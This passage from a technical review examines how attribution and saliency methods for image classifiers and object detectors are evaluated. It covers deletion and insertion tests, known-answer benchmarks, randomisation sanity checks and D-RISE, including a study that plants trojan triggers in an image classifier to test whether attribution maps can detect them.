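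Rankings also varied from image to image within a dataset. Gevaert and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods come in the same order on every image and 0 if the order is random. Alpha was fairly low for most tests. Even a correct average ranking may therefore be a poor guide to which method gives the best map for a particular image.

In *Playing the Network Backward*, by contrast, the localisation-tuned method kept its lead when the dataset changed from ImageNet-S to Pascal VOC. On Pascal VOC, it put 0.459 of its attribution inside the object's outline, against 0.413 for the best existing method. This was a relative lead of 11%, compared with 10% on ImageNet-S. The Pascal VOC comparison favoured the existing methods, because they got new settings for that dataset while the new method kept its settings from ImageNet-S.

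The runner-up did change, from two relevance-propagation methods to an attention-based one. Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units that contributed to the score. The relevance-propagation methods led on faithfulness on both datasets, so that part of the ranking also held. With settings chosen for each network, the new method also led on localisation on VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613) and ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711). This is good evidence that a method can keep its lead on new images, but both datasets consist of everyday photographs with distinct objects.

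Aerial and satellite images are a harder case because a single scene can contain fields, roads and houses, each with its own label, and there is no background in the usual sense. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined five attribution methods and ten tests on three datasets of such images.

In one of their examples, a classifier gave "agricultural land" a probability of 0.90. Blacking out a patch of the field raised the probability to 0.99, and with most of the image black it was still 0.38. An occlusion map would wrongly suggest that the patch had counted against the label, and a deletion test would have the same problem. Part of the problem is that a patch smaller than the field leaves plenty of the field visible.

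Localisation tests are also less informative when one class covers most of the scene. If it covers 90%, even a random map puts about 90% of its attribution on that class. Klotz and colleagues found stability and randomisation tests more reliable on these images, though neither kind shows that a map is correct.

They also point out a weakness of Grad-CAM when a scene contains several objects of the same class. Suppose one filter responds equally to two aeroplanes of the same size, but the gradient of the class score is 3 at the first and 1 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients into a single weight for the filter, so both aeroplanes get the same credit and the map can't show that the first mattered three times as much. This may do little harm when the question is whether a scene contains aeroplanes, but a detector's user often wants an explanation for one particular aeroplane.

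### Changing the replacement value

The black patch in the field also illustrates Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that a damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. The patch adds sharp edges and a shape of its own, so a change in the score reflects both the loss of the original content and the model's response to the patch.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much this can matter. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and tested attribution maps for 116 scans. They removed patches in steps of 5%, using four methods. Three filled the patches with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, prevents other patches from taking information from the removed ones inside the transformer.

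The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where smaller is better. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to rollout to make the map specific to a class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
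| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, not meaningfully better than random, but Grad-CAM did far better than random when the test used attention masking instead.

Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between these two tests, but the score for random removal did. With black patches, random removal scored close to 0.333, about what a model would score if it split its confidence evenly among the three classes from the first removal onwards. Black patches apparently ruined the prediction wherever they fell, so a map that picked the right patches could score hardly any better than random removal.

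Grad-CAM was clearly ahead of random when the replacement value was white, even though white and black were equally far outside the normal range. This result doesn't fit the explanation given by Poolpol and colleagues, who blame replacement with fixed values in general. The effect seems to depend on how a particular model reacts to a particular value, which is hard to know without testing it.

They also conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. That seems too strong for the top two methods, which were the same in all four columns and never more than 0.010 apart. The replacement affected whether the test could identify a good map more than it affected which map ranked first. These results come from one model, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly.

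The ranking did change when Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over all three classes. They did this because attention rollout gives the same map for every class, so comparing it with Grad-CAM is unfair when the test follows a single class. Grad-CAM went from joint best, at 0.336, to worst of the eight methods in the class-independent comparison, at 0.475. Much of its advantage had come from producing a map specific to the class being tested.

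### Making removal less disruptive

Attention masking avoids strange pixel values, but it works only on networks with attention and requires access to their internals. A network trained only on complete images may also behave oddly when most patches are missing, however they are removed. The wide gap between Grad-CAM and the random baseline shows that the test can separate methods, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is correct.

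A simpler precaution is to remove fewer pixels. Gevaert and colleagues stopped their deletion test after removing 15% of the pixels, because each further removal makes the image less like those the classifier was trained on. The test therefore covers only the top of the ranking.

In ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from the images, train a new classifier on the altered images and measure how much accuracy drops. Because the new classifier was trained on images with deleted pixels, their unfamiliarity should no longer affect its accuracy.

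Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for two reasons. First, the retrained classifier can learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so the test measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones the original model used. If the original classifier recognised cows by the grass, a retrained one could still do well without the grass by using the cow, and ROAR would give a poor score to a map that correctly highlighted the grass. Second, the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as when cutting out exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole.

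Another option is to train a classifier once on images with patches missing at random, then use the same classifier both to produce and to test all the maps. This takes less compute than retraining after every removal, but the classifier is a different model from the original. An engineer who wants to explain a system already in use would have to show that the extra training hadn't changed what the model relies on.

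ROAD (remove and debias) leaves the model alone and disguises the damage. It fills removed pixels with a blend of their surroundings plus some noise, which avoids hard edges. As Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, describe it, the test runs twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant. The score is the average difference between the class probabilities:

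$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\left(p_{\text{least},k} - p_{\text{most},k}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of pixels removed, and Domeniconi and colleagues used 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The subtraction cancels out damage that lowers both probabilities equally. The cancellation is only partial, because the two orders remove different parts of the image. A random map should score about zero, since its "most relevant" pixels are no different from its "least relevant" ones.

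### Whether the tests agree

According to Gevaert and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that tests meant to measure the same thing often correlated weakly, so the choice of test can affect how methods rank. Details such as the replacement value and the order of removal also had a large influence on the scores.

Gevaert and colleagues found mostly low correlations between different kinds of test, but usually much higher ones between versions of the same test. In the deletion test on ImageNet, scores from replacing pixels with the mean colour correlated at 0.87 with scores from blurring them and at 0.85 with scores from using random values. In the insertion test, the correlation between mean colour and random values was only 0.54. This may be because insertion starts from an image made up entirely of replacement values, whereas their deletion test never replaced more than 15%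 of the image.

These correlations compare scores across images for each method and are then averaged over the methods. They show that the same images tend to score well with either replacement, but the ranking of the methods could still differ between the two replacements.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined method rankings directly in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 measures for evaluating them, with 7,560 combinations in all. The inputs include ordinary photographs, retinal scans, satellite images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe a surface as a set of points. They used three datasets and three network architectures for each kind of input.

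On ResNet-50, a method's rank varied between faithfulness measures with an average standard deviation of 3.35 places. Fourteen methods could run on that network, and random ranks from 1 to 14 would have a standard deviation of about 4.0, so the measures agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The average standard deviation stayed between 3.25 and 3.45 when the network or image dataset changed.

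The attribution method made much more difference. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks clustered more tightly than random ones in nine combinations of image dataset and network. The faithfulness measures agreed in all nine for expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and in none for occlusion. Zhou and Shah proved occlusion unbeatable on two tests for text classifiers, so a method can be the best possible on one measure and still rank inconsistently across a wider set.

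Because disagreement alone doesn't show which tests are at fault, Domeniconi and colleagues used maps that are worthless by design. One of them, HalfCAM, sets every pixel to 0.5 except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. They tried it on 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers.

HalfCAM did about as well as real methods on Average Drop, a common measure of how much confidence the classifier loses when the image is multiplied by the map. Multiplying by 0.5 dims the image but leaves everything visible, so the classifier still recognises the object. HalfCAM also did well on ADCC, which combines Average Drop with a penalty for large maps and a check that the map stays similar when recomputed on the masked image. ROAD correctly gave it a low score.

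Domeniconi and colleagues also tested the measures on images where the correct attribution map was known. They pasted coloured shapes onto crowded illustrations whose backgrounds carried no information about the class, and trained classifiers to about 99% accuracy. The correct map was therefore the shape itself. Across ten attribution methods, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with how well the maps matched the shapes.

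ROAD has a limitation too, because its score depends only on how a heatmap ranks the pixels. Raising every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth makes weak areas look almost as strong as the peak, but the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Deletion and insertion tests have the same limitation, so a heatmap can look misleadingly broad or sharp without any effect on the result.

### From classifiers to other tasks

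All of these comparisons explain class scores, so they don't show which method is best for a detector or a segmentation model. The closest evidence comes from Swin and PVT-v2, transformers that process an image at several scales. According to Nishankar and colleagues, they were designed this way because dense prediction, which includes segmentation, needs multi-scale features. Method rankings differed even between these two networks. Grad-CAM was joint first in the pointing game on Swin-B but fifth on PVT-v2, where VarGrad had the best score on the outline measure. A detector built on either network has more layers and a different output, so the methods could rank differently again.

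The problems with the tests are more likely to carry over than the rankings, because many of these problems arise before the network produces any output. A black patch that disturbs a network's features will disturb them whether the last layer produces a class or a box. Segmentation models also label roads, sky and fields, so the difficulty with large regions in aerial images should affect them too. Saturation of the pointing game depends on box size, though, so it should be less of a problem when the objects are small.

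Gevaert and colleagues recommend that developers compare methods on their own data, starting with a random map as a baseline and a pilot on a small number of images (64 in the paper's ImageNet example), and drop any test that ranks the methods inconsistently. The random baseline takes little work, and it exposed the failure of black replacement on the breast scans. Without it, a deletion area of 0.347 for Grad-CAM would have looked like a good result.

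## Experiments with known answers and with randomised models

Deletion and insertion tests damage the image, and the damage itself can change the model's output. Some researchers avoid this by building the data or the network so that they know in advance which regions the model can or must use, then comparing the attribution map with those regions. A method fails if it highlights a region the network could not have used, and this result does not depend on choosing a value to replace deleted pixels. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method that finds a planted watermark may still miss what a network relies on in an ordinary photograph.

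### Making one feature decide the label

The simplest way to create a known answer is to add a cue to every image of one class, but the network may not use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which dogs and birds had different backgrounds. The classifier did well on the background alone, so the experimenters expected a correct attribution map to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well on the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

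They solved this by scrambling the labels before adding the cue. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then altered the images now labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark. At $r = 0.5$ the species carries no information about the label, so a network that ignores the alteration should score about 50%. The chance of such a network getting 95% of 200 test images right is below one in $10^{43}$, so a network that accurate must be using the alteration.

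The measure is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and the share should be close to 1. The region has to cover every place where the alteration could appear, because the network can also use its absence as evidence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty top edge.

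Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on similar-looking species, each with one of five alterations (blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark), and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution across many combinations of the other features. SHAP did best, putting on average 69% of its attribution inside a region covering 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. No method was consistently close to 100%, and most detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent.

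The methods also tracked poorly how much a network relied on the alteration. The share should have risen with accuracy during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also found bold watermarks more easily than faint ones, which limits its use because people can usually spot bold watermarks without help.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird is informative as well, and the right answer becomes a range. Zhou and colleagues derive it from the Shapley value, which averages what a group of features adds to accuracy when it comes first and when it comes second. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with no features, 1 with the alteration and at most $r$ with the bird alone. The alteration's contribution is therefore at least

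$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r)$$

The total gain to divide is 0.5, so the alteration's share is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. SHAP's share fell as $r$ rose for watermarks, as it should, but not for the other alterations. This failure is weaker evidence against a method than a failure at $r = 0.5$, because the bound applies to how accuracy is divided over a whole test set, while a map explains one prediction.

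The same procedure works on text. In a set of beer reviews with random labels, Zhou and colleagues changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention weight.

### Rules that combine several objects

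A detector may combine an object with its surroundings rather than rely on a single cue in one place, such as a watermark. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tests methods on networks that follow more complicated rules. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64 by 64 pixel images that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4), all in random positions.

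The labels follow one of seven rules. Under the simplest, an image is positive if it contains the large box. Under one of the five complex rules, an image with the large box is positive only if it also contains the small box, and if the large box is missing, the label depends on the letter. Kim and colleagues can generate unlimited images, and they check that a network has learned the rule by testing it on new ones with every combination of objects.

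A map counted as successful when more than half of its attribution lay on the objects that mattered. Under the two simple rules, most methods met this criterion on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps look cleaner. Adding an irrelevant object to the image drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the network's rule hadn't changed.

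Complex rules were harder for every method. Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT barely reached the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. Only one form of relevance propagation succeeded on all the combinations of objects for a complex rule, and it did so for just one rule. Integrated gradients highlighted almost every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

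The small box covers 16 of 4,096 pixels, or 0.4% of the image, so a coarse map can't meet the threshold of having half its attribution inside the box, even if it is centred correctly. This may explain part of Grad-CAM's drop, but finer-grained methods dropped too.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst combinations of objects, every method fell far below the threshold even under the simple rules. The researchers suggest treating the scores on black backgrounds as a rough upper bound for real images. This seems reasonable for scenes with many objects, which are common in detection and segmentation, though nobody knows how often real detectors follow rules this complicated.

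Even when the rule is known, the correct map can depend on a convention. If a rule requires both boxes and one is missing, Kim and colleagues list no object that the map should highlight, whereas Zhou and colleagues would include the places where the missing box could have been.

### Disconnecting parts of the image

The tests above rely on training to make a network use certain features. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, instead change the network so that certain pixels cannot affect the output. In their test, DiFull, they arrange four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, pass each through the network separately and give each its own final classifier, so the score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, which exposes methods that highlight anything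 resembling the class.

The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell, so an even spread gets 0.25. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) ran the test on deeper networks, with 2,000 maps per method.

Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could have affected the score. The experiment confirms the weakness that Klotz and colleagues pointed out with two aeroplanes, which arises because Grad-CAM averages the gradients. Layer-CAM, a related method that doesn't average them, avoided the error.

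Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, such as integrated gradients, got almost perfect results, but this was guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero whatever the network has learned. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph can't change the score. These results show that the methods don't assign credit to pixels that can't affect the score, but they don't show that the methods find the right pixels within the connected photograph.

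RISE did poorly, partly because its maps were noisy. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 random masks, while the original work used 4,000 to 8,000. The measure may also explain part of the result. Because RISE averages scores over masks, a disconnected pixel gets roughly the overall average, not zero. Suppose the pixels in the correct cell get 0.5 and those in the other three cells get 0.4. The ranking is right, but the correct cell receives only 0.5 / 1.7, or 29%, of the attribution. A deletion test, which uses only the ranking, would not penalise the map. This matters for detection because D-RISE uses the same kind of mask.

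Rao and colleagues also compared methods on an ordinary grid of four different classes, without the disconnections. Integrated gradients, applied to the pixels, spread positive attribution almost evenly over the four cells. Grad-CAM did much better, but it explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. When they applied integrated gradients to the same layer, the two methods did about equally well. Blurring the pixel-level maps had a similar effect. On VGG19, integrated gradients with a wide blur outperformed Grad-CAM while still explaining the whole network.

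Apparent differences between methods may therefore come from differences in layer or map resolution. But the ordinary grid does not guarantee a known correct answer. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, the network may use features of one as evidence for the other, so a map that spreads across both could be faithful.

### Finding planted triggers

Engineers often want to use attribution maps to find a fault they don't know about. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated this by planting faults called trojans. They retrained an ImageNet classifier with a small number of altered images so that specific triggers produce specific wrong labels. For example, a smiley-face patch anywhere in the picture makes the network output "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Three other patches work on 92% to 98% of the images they target.

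They then applied 16 standard methods to 100 images containing patches, on ResNet50 and VGG19, and measured the correlation between each map and the patch's true position. They also included an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than it on average, and the rest did not.

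The result is discouraging because the conditions were favourable. The maps were of images that already contained the trigger, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown fault might have no such image. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has trouble with very small or very large features and with groups of features, so its success with patches of one size may not extend to other faults.

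How badly the other methods score depends on the measure. If the score is the average distance between the map and the true mask at each pixel, all the methods except occlusion nearly always score worse than a blank map of zeros. This measure favours a blank map because the patch is small. The patch covers 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 8.2%, so a blank map has an average error of only 0.082. A map with 0.8 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else would show the patch clearly and have a correlation of 1 with the mask, but its average error would be higher, at 0.108.

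Even a faithful map could score below 1 on the correlation, because the network may recognise the smiley face by its eyes, and the map would then cover only part of the patch. Scoring lower than an edge detector is stronger evidence against an attribution method, because an edge detector doesn't depend on the network and highlights edges all over the image.

### Known answers for questions and boxes

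All the image tests so far use classifiers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) extends the approach to visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. It starts from CLEVR, a collection of scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with matching questions. A program draws the scenes, so the exact position of every object is known. For a question such as "What colour is the small cube?", a good map should concentrate on the small cube.

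This design has an advantage over watermarks because the same picture has different right answers for different questions, so a method that highlights the most striking object regardless of the question will fail. But the right answer is less certain than in DiFull, because the network can use other objects. To find the small cube, for example, the network may have to compare it with a large one, and a faithful map could then include both.

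Models for CLEVR typically choose from a short list of answers, as a classifier chooses a class, whereas current vision-language models write free text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) introduces an attribution method for models that write out their reasoning, and tests it with deletion and insertion instead of known answers. The experiments use one fixed response per question from Qwen3-VL-8B and test the maps on six benchmarks.

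The procedure of Zhou and colleagues would be easy to adapt to vision-language models. A researcher could train a model on pictures with randomly assigned answers and a small stamp that determines the answer, then check whether the attribution map highlights the stamp. For segmentation, a network could process the left and right halves of an image separately, as in DiFull. Any attribution to the right half for a prediction about a region on the left would then be an error.

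In their work on D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues planted biases in a detector by adding synthetic markers that it would learn to depend on. They then measured how well the maps revealed the markers. They report that D-RISE outperformed the methods they borrowed from classification, which were Grad-CAM and plain gradients applied to the class probability of a detection.

The comparison somewhat favours D-RISE, because D-RISE explains both the class and the position of a box while the other two methods explain only the class. If a marker affects where the detector draws the box, a map of the class probability may correctly leave it out. The dog-and-bird problem applies here too. A detector can often find an object without its marker, so a missed marker is an error only if removing the marker changes the detection.

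### Randomising a classifier

Randomisation checks need no planted answer. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the check. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector and hardly changed even when the researchers randomised every layer.

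The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. On a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between the absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The image is a factor in the attribution, and it stays the same when the weights change. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, so a map of a white digit on black will look like the digit whatever the network has learned.

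In their second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so a person could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images alone can make a method fail the randomisation test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network has to use it and an untrained one has nothing else to respond to. The maps for both networks may therefore be correct to show the digit, and their similarity is little evidence that the method is flawed. The same could be true of ImageNet, where a single object often fills the centre of the image.

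They put the argument in causal terms. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher tests, so it confounds the comparison. Their correction averages over the tasks $t$ from which an image $x$ might have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for a model trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for an untrained one. The original check corresponds to using only natural tasks.

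Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on one group of classes, which included espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another, they added shapes to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Here too, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

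These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, since one clear case of dependence is enough, but they don't show that it is a good method. Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and relied mainly on example pictures, and the network for the ImageNet pairs was only about 77% accurate. They also did not examine the shuffled-label check, although a single digit on a black background could confound it in the same way. They conclude that the weight check, when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to distinguish between existing methods.

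The original failure still matters in practice, because an unchanged map is no help in debugging, whatever the reason for the similarity.

### Randomising a detector

Padmanabhan and colleagues applied both checks to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. For the weight check, they used three detectors trained on COCO. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, while SSD and EfficientDet-D0 detect objects in one pass. The four attribution methods were guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They made separate maps for the class and for each box coordinate.

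They randomised the weights in stages, starting from the output, and judged the maps by eye on 15 images. Each combination of detector and method gained or lost a point on each of six criteria. It lost points if the randomised detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector, showed only the object in question or contained artefacts. It gained points if the map covered more than one object, or changed in texture or in its range of values. A combination with at least one favourable criterion received a bonus point, so the maximum was 7. The SmoothGrad versions scored the same as the originals.

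| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method. The evidence for this is thin, because the scores come from subjective judgements on 15 images and the four methods are really two pairs of related methods. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients at units called ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so on that detector the method reduces to the plain gradient, which passed the original check on classifiers. Some of the difference between detectors therefore comes from comparing different methods.

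Padmanabhan and colleagues also draw conflicting conclusions about the weight check. In their results, they state that all the methods pass it, but elsewhere they state that Faster R-CNN fails it and that SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights. The scoring rule helps explain the conflict, because one favourable criterion out of six counts as a pass. For guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN, three criteria were favourable and three unfavourable, so they cancelled out and the total of 1 came only from the bonus point.

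The numerical comparison has a different problem. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how much the class maps changed with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula for one window is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{ab}}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

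where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. On Faster R-CNN, the randomised maps showed a checkerboard pattern. The bright centre of the pattern moved across the image, but the fine grid stayed the same, so the similarity came out high.

In a four-pixel window, if one map has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other has 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, the SSIM is 0.64, although the second map is only half as bright. If the first map has 1, 1, 0, 0 instead, its mean and variance are unchanged, but the SSIM falls to 0. A shared checkerboard can therefore give two maps a high SSIM even when they emphasise different parts of the image. The checkerboard is a real defect in the map, but it prevents SSIM from showing whether the rest of the map responds to the weights.

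A method could also pass the weight check for a box coordinate and still explain the wrong output. On a photograph of a person, the trained detectors' maps highlighted the hands, eyes and face both for the class and for the left edge of the box. The detectors may use those parts for both outputs. But if the map for the left edge showed the evidence for "person" instead, it would still change when the weights were randomised, so the weight check would not reveal the error. A known-answer test could reveal it if one planted cue determined the class and another determined the position of the edge.

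For the second check, Padmanabhan and colleagues used sonar images of marine debris because training on COCO takes much longer. They trained one SSD detector normally and another with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. All four methods gave different maps for the two detectors. The maps for a chain differed substantially, but for some objects only the texture and attribution strength changed. In the examples shown, peak values differed by a factor of more than ten trillion. Rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum would hide this difference. The researchers recommend running the check separately for each class.

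They ran this check only on SSD, so their conclusion that EfficientDet-D0 passes both checks goes beyond their experiments.

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested D-RISE on a detector with randomised weights and report that the maps became unintelligible. This was almost certain to happen, because D-RISE uses only the detector's outputs, and random weights turn those outputs into noise. Any method that uses only outputs will tend to pass this test for the same reason, however well or badly it explains a trained detector.

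## Deletion and insertion tests on object detectors

A detector may return different boxes at each step of a deletion test, so the tester has to decide which box, if any, still counts as the original detection, and how to combine its position, class and confidence into one score. D-RISE was an early solution, and later tests adapt its score.

### How D-RISE explains a detection

Petsiuk and colleagues describe each of the detector's proposals $d_j$ by its box corners $L_j$, an objectness score $O_j$ (the probability that the box contains any object) and a list of class probabilities $P_j$. They describe the detection they want to explain, $d_t$, in the same way, giving its class a probability of 1.

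D-RISE covers the image with random masks, as RISE does, and runs the detector on each masked image. It then compares every proposal with the original detection:

$$s(d_t,d_j)=\mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

The middle factor is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of class probabilities have the same proportions. Because the factors multiply, one low factor is enough to make the score low. Each mask $M_i$ gets the score of its best proposal as its weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks:

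$$H_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_j s(d_t,d_j^{\,i})\Big)M_i$$

Suppose the detector finds a dog, and one mask leaves its head visible. The best proposal has an IoU of 0.8 with the original box and an objectness of 0.9, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.3. The cosine similarity is $0.6/\sqrt{0.6^2+0.3^2} = 0.89$, so the mask's weight is 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.64. If another mask hides the head and the two probabilities swap, the weight falls to 0.32. Over thousands of masks, the head's pixels receive more weight than the rest.

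Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. The same runs can be reused for every detection in the image, because only the comparison with $d_t$ changes. D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector did not report. When one detector missed a backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector picked up some evidence for the backpack but lost it at a later stage.

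Petsiuk and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on explanations of all of YOLOv3's detections on the COCO validation images. D-RISE scored best on both, with a deletion area of 0.044, against 0.046 for plain gradients and 0.076 for Grad-CAM, and an insertion area of 0.562, against 0.456 and 0.405. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because D-RISE's deletion lead over plain gradients is only 0.002 and the tests use the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to build its maps. Grad-CAM was also a weak baseline on this network, where it amounts to showing one feature grid shared by many detections, so it highlights every object of a similar class.

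The finding about context has held up better. To see whether cases like the tap and the ski poles were isolated, Petsiuk and colleagues aligned and averaged the maps for all detections of each class. The average map for sinks had high values above the box, where the tap usually is, because COCO's labels for sinks don't include the tap. They also compared maps for wrong detections with maps for the correct ones. In one case an umbrella's handle had stretched its box, and in another the surroundings had led the detector to mistake a television for a microwave.

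### Following the right object

A deletion test on a detector can mislead if it measures the score for a class instead of for a specific object. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras et al., 2024) gives the example of two people working beside a robot arm. Removing the pixels that matter for one person makes that detection disappear, but the highest score for "human" stays high because the detector still finds the other person.

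Their remedy, D-Deletion, counts a proposal only if it has the right class $C_t$ and its IoU with the original box exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The score at each step is

$$\max_j\; O_j\cdot\mathbb{1}[C_j=C_t]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{IoU}(d_t,d_j)>\gamma]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Andres and colleagues compared this with a class-only version that leaves out the last factor. They used YOLOv8 on images of a robot assembling battery kits, which often contain several identical batteries. The table gives the average areas over five classes of object.

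| Method | Class-only deletion | D-Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.084 |
| RISE | 0.286 | 0.147 |
| D-RISE | 0.245 | 0.034 |

The top-ranked method changes from LIME to D-RISE when the score tracks an individual object instead of its class. For individual batteries, D-RISE's area under the curve falls from 0.621 to 0.031. A developer who used the class-only test would not have chosen D-RISE, the only one of the three methods that can tell the batteries apart.

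This evidence is weak because the dataset has only seven images. Elsewhere in the paper, D-RISE with the same number of masks scores 0.365 and 0.043 on these images. The difference is sizeable, but D-RISE's rank relative to LIME stays the same.

D-Deletion also screens out false detections elsewhere in the image, because it ties the score to one box. The effect is visible in the researchers' other dataset, where each image contains at most one robot gripper. The two tests should therefore nearly agree for grippers, yet D-RISE scores 0.278 on the class-only test and 0.006 on D-Deletion. On average, the original detection disappeared once about 0.6% of the pixels were gone, so it can add only about 0.006 to the area under the curve. The rest of the class-only score must come from "gripper" boxes that YOLOv8 reported elsewhere later in the test, when the image was badly damaged.

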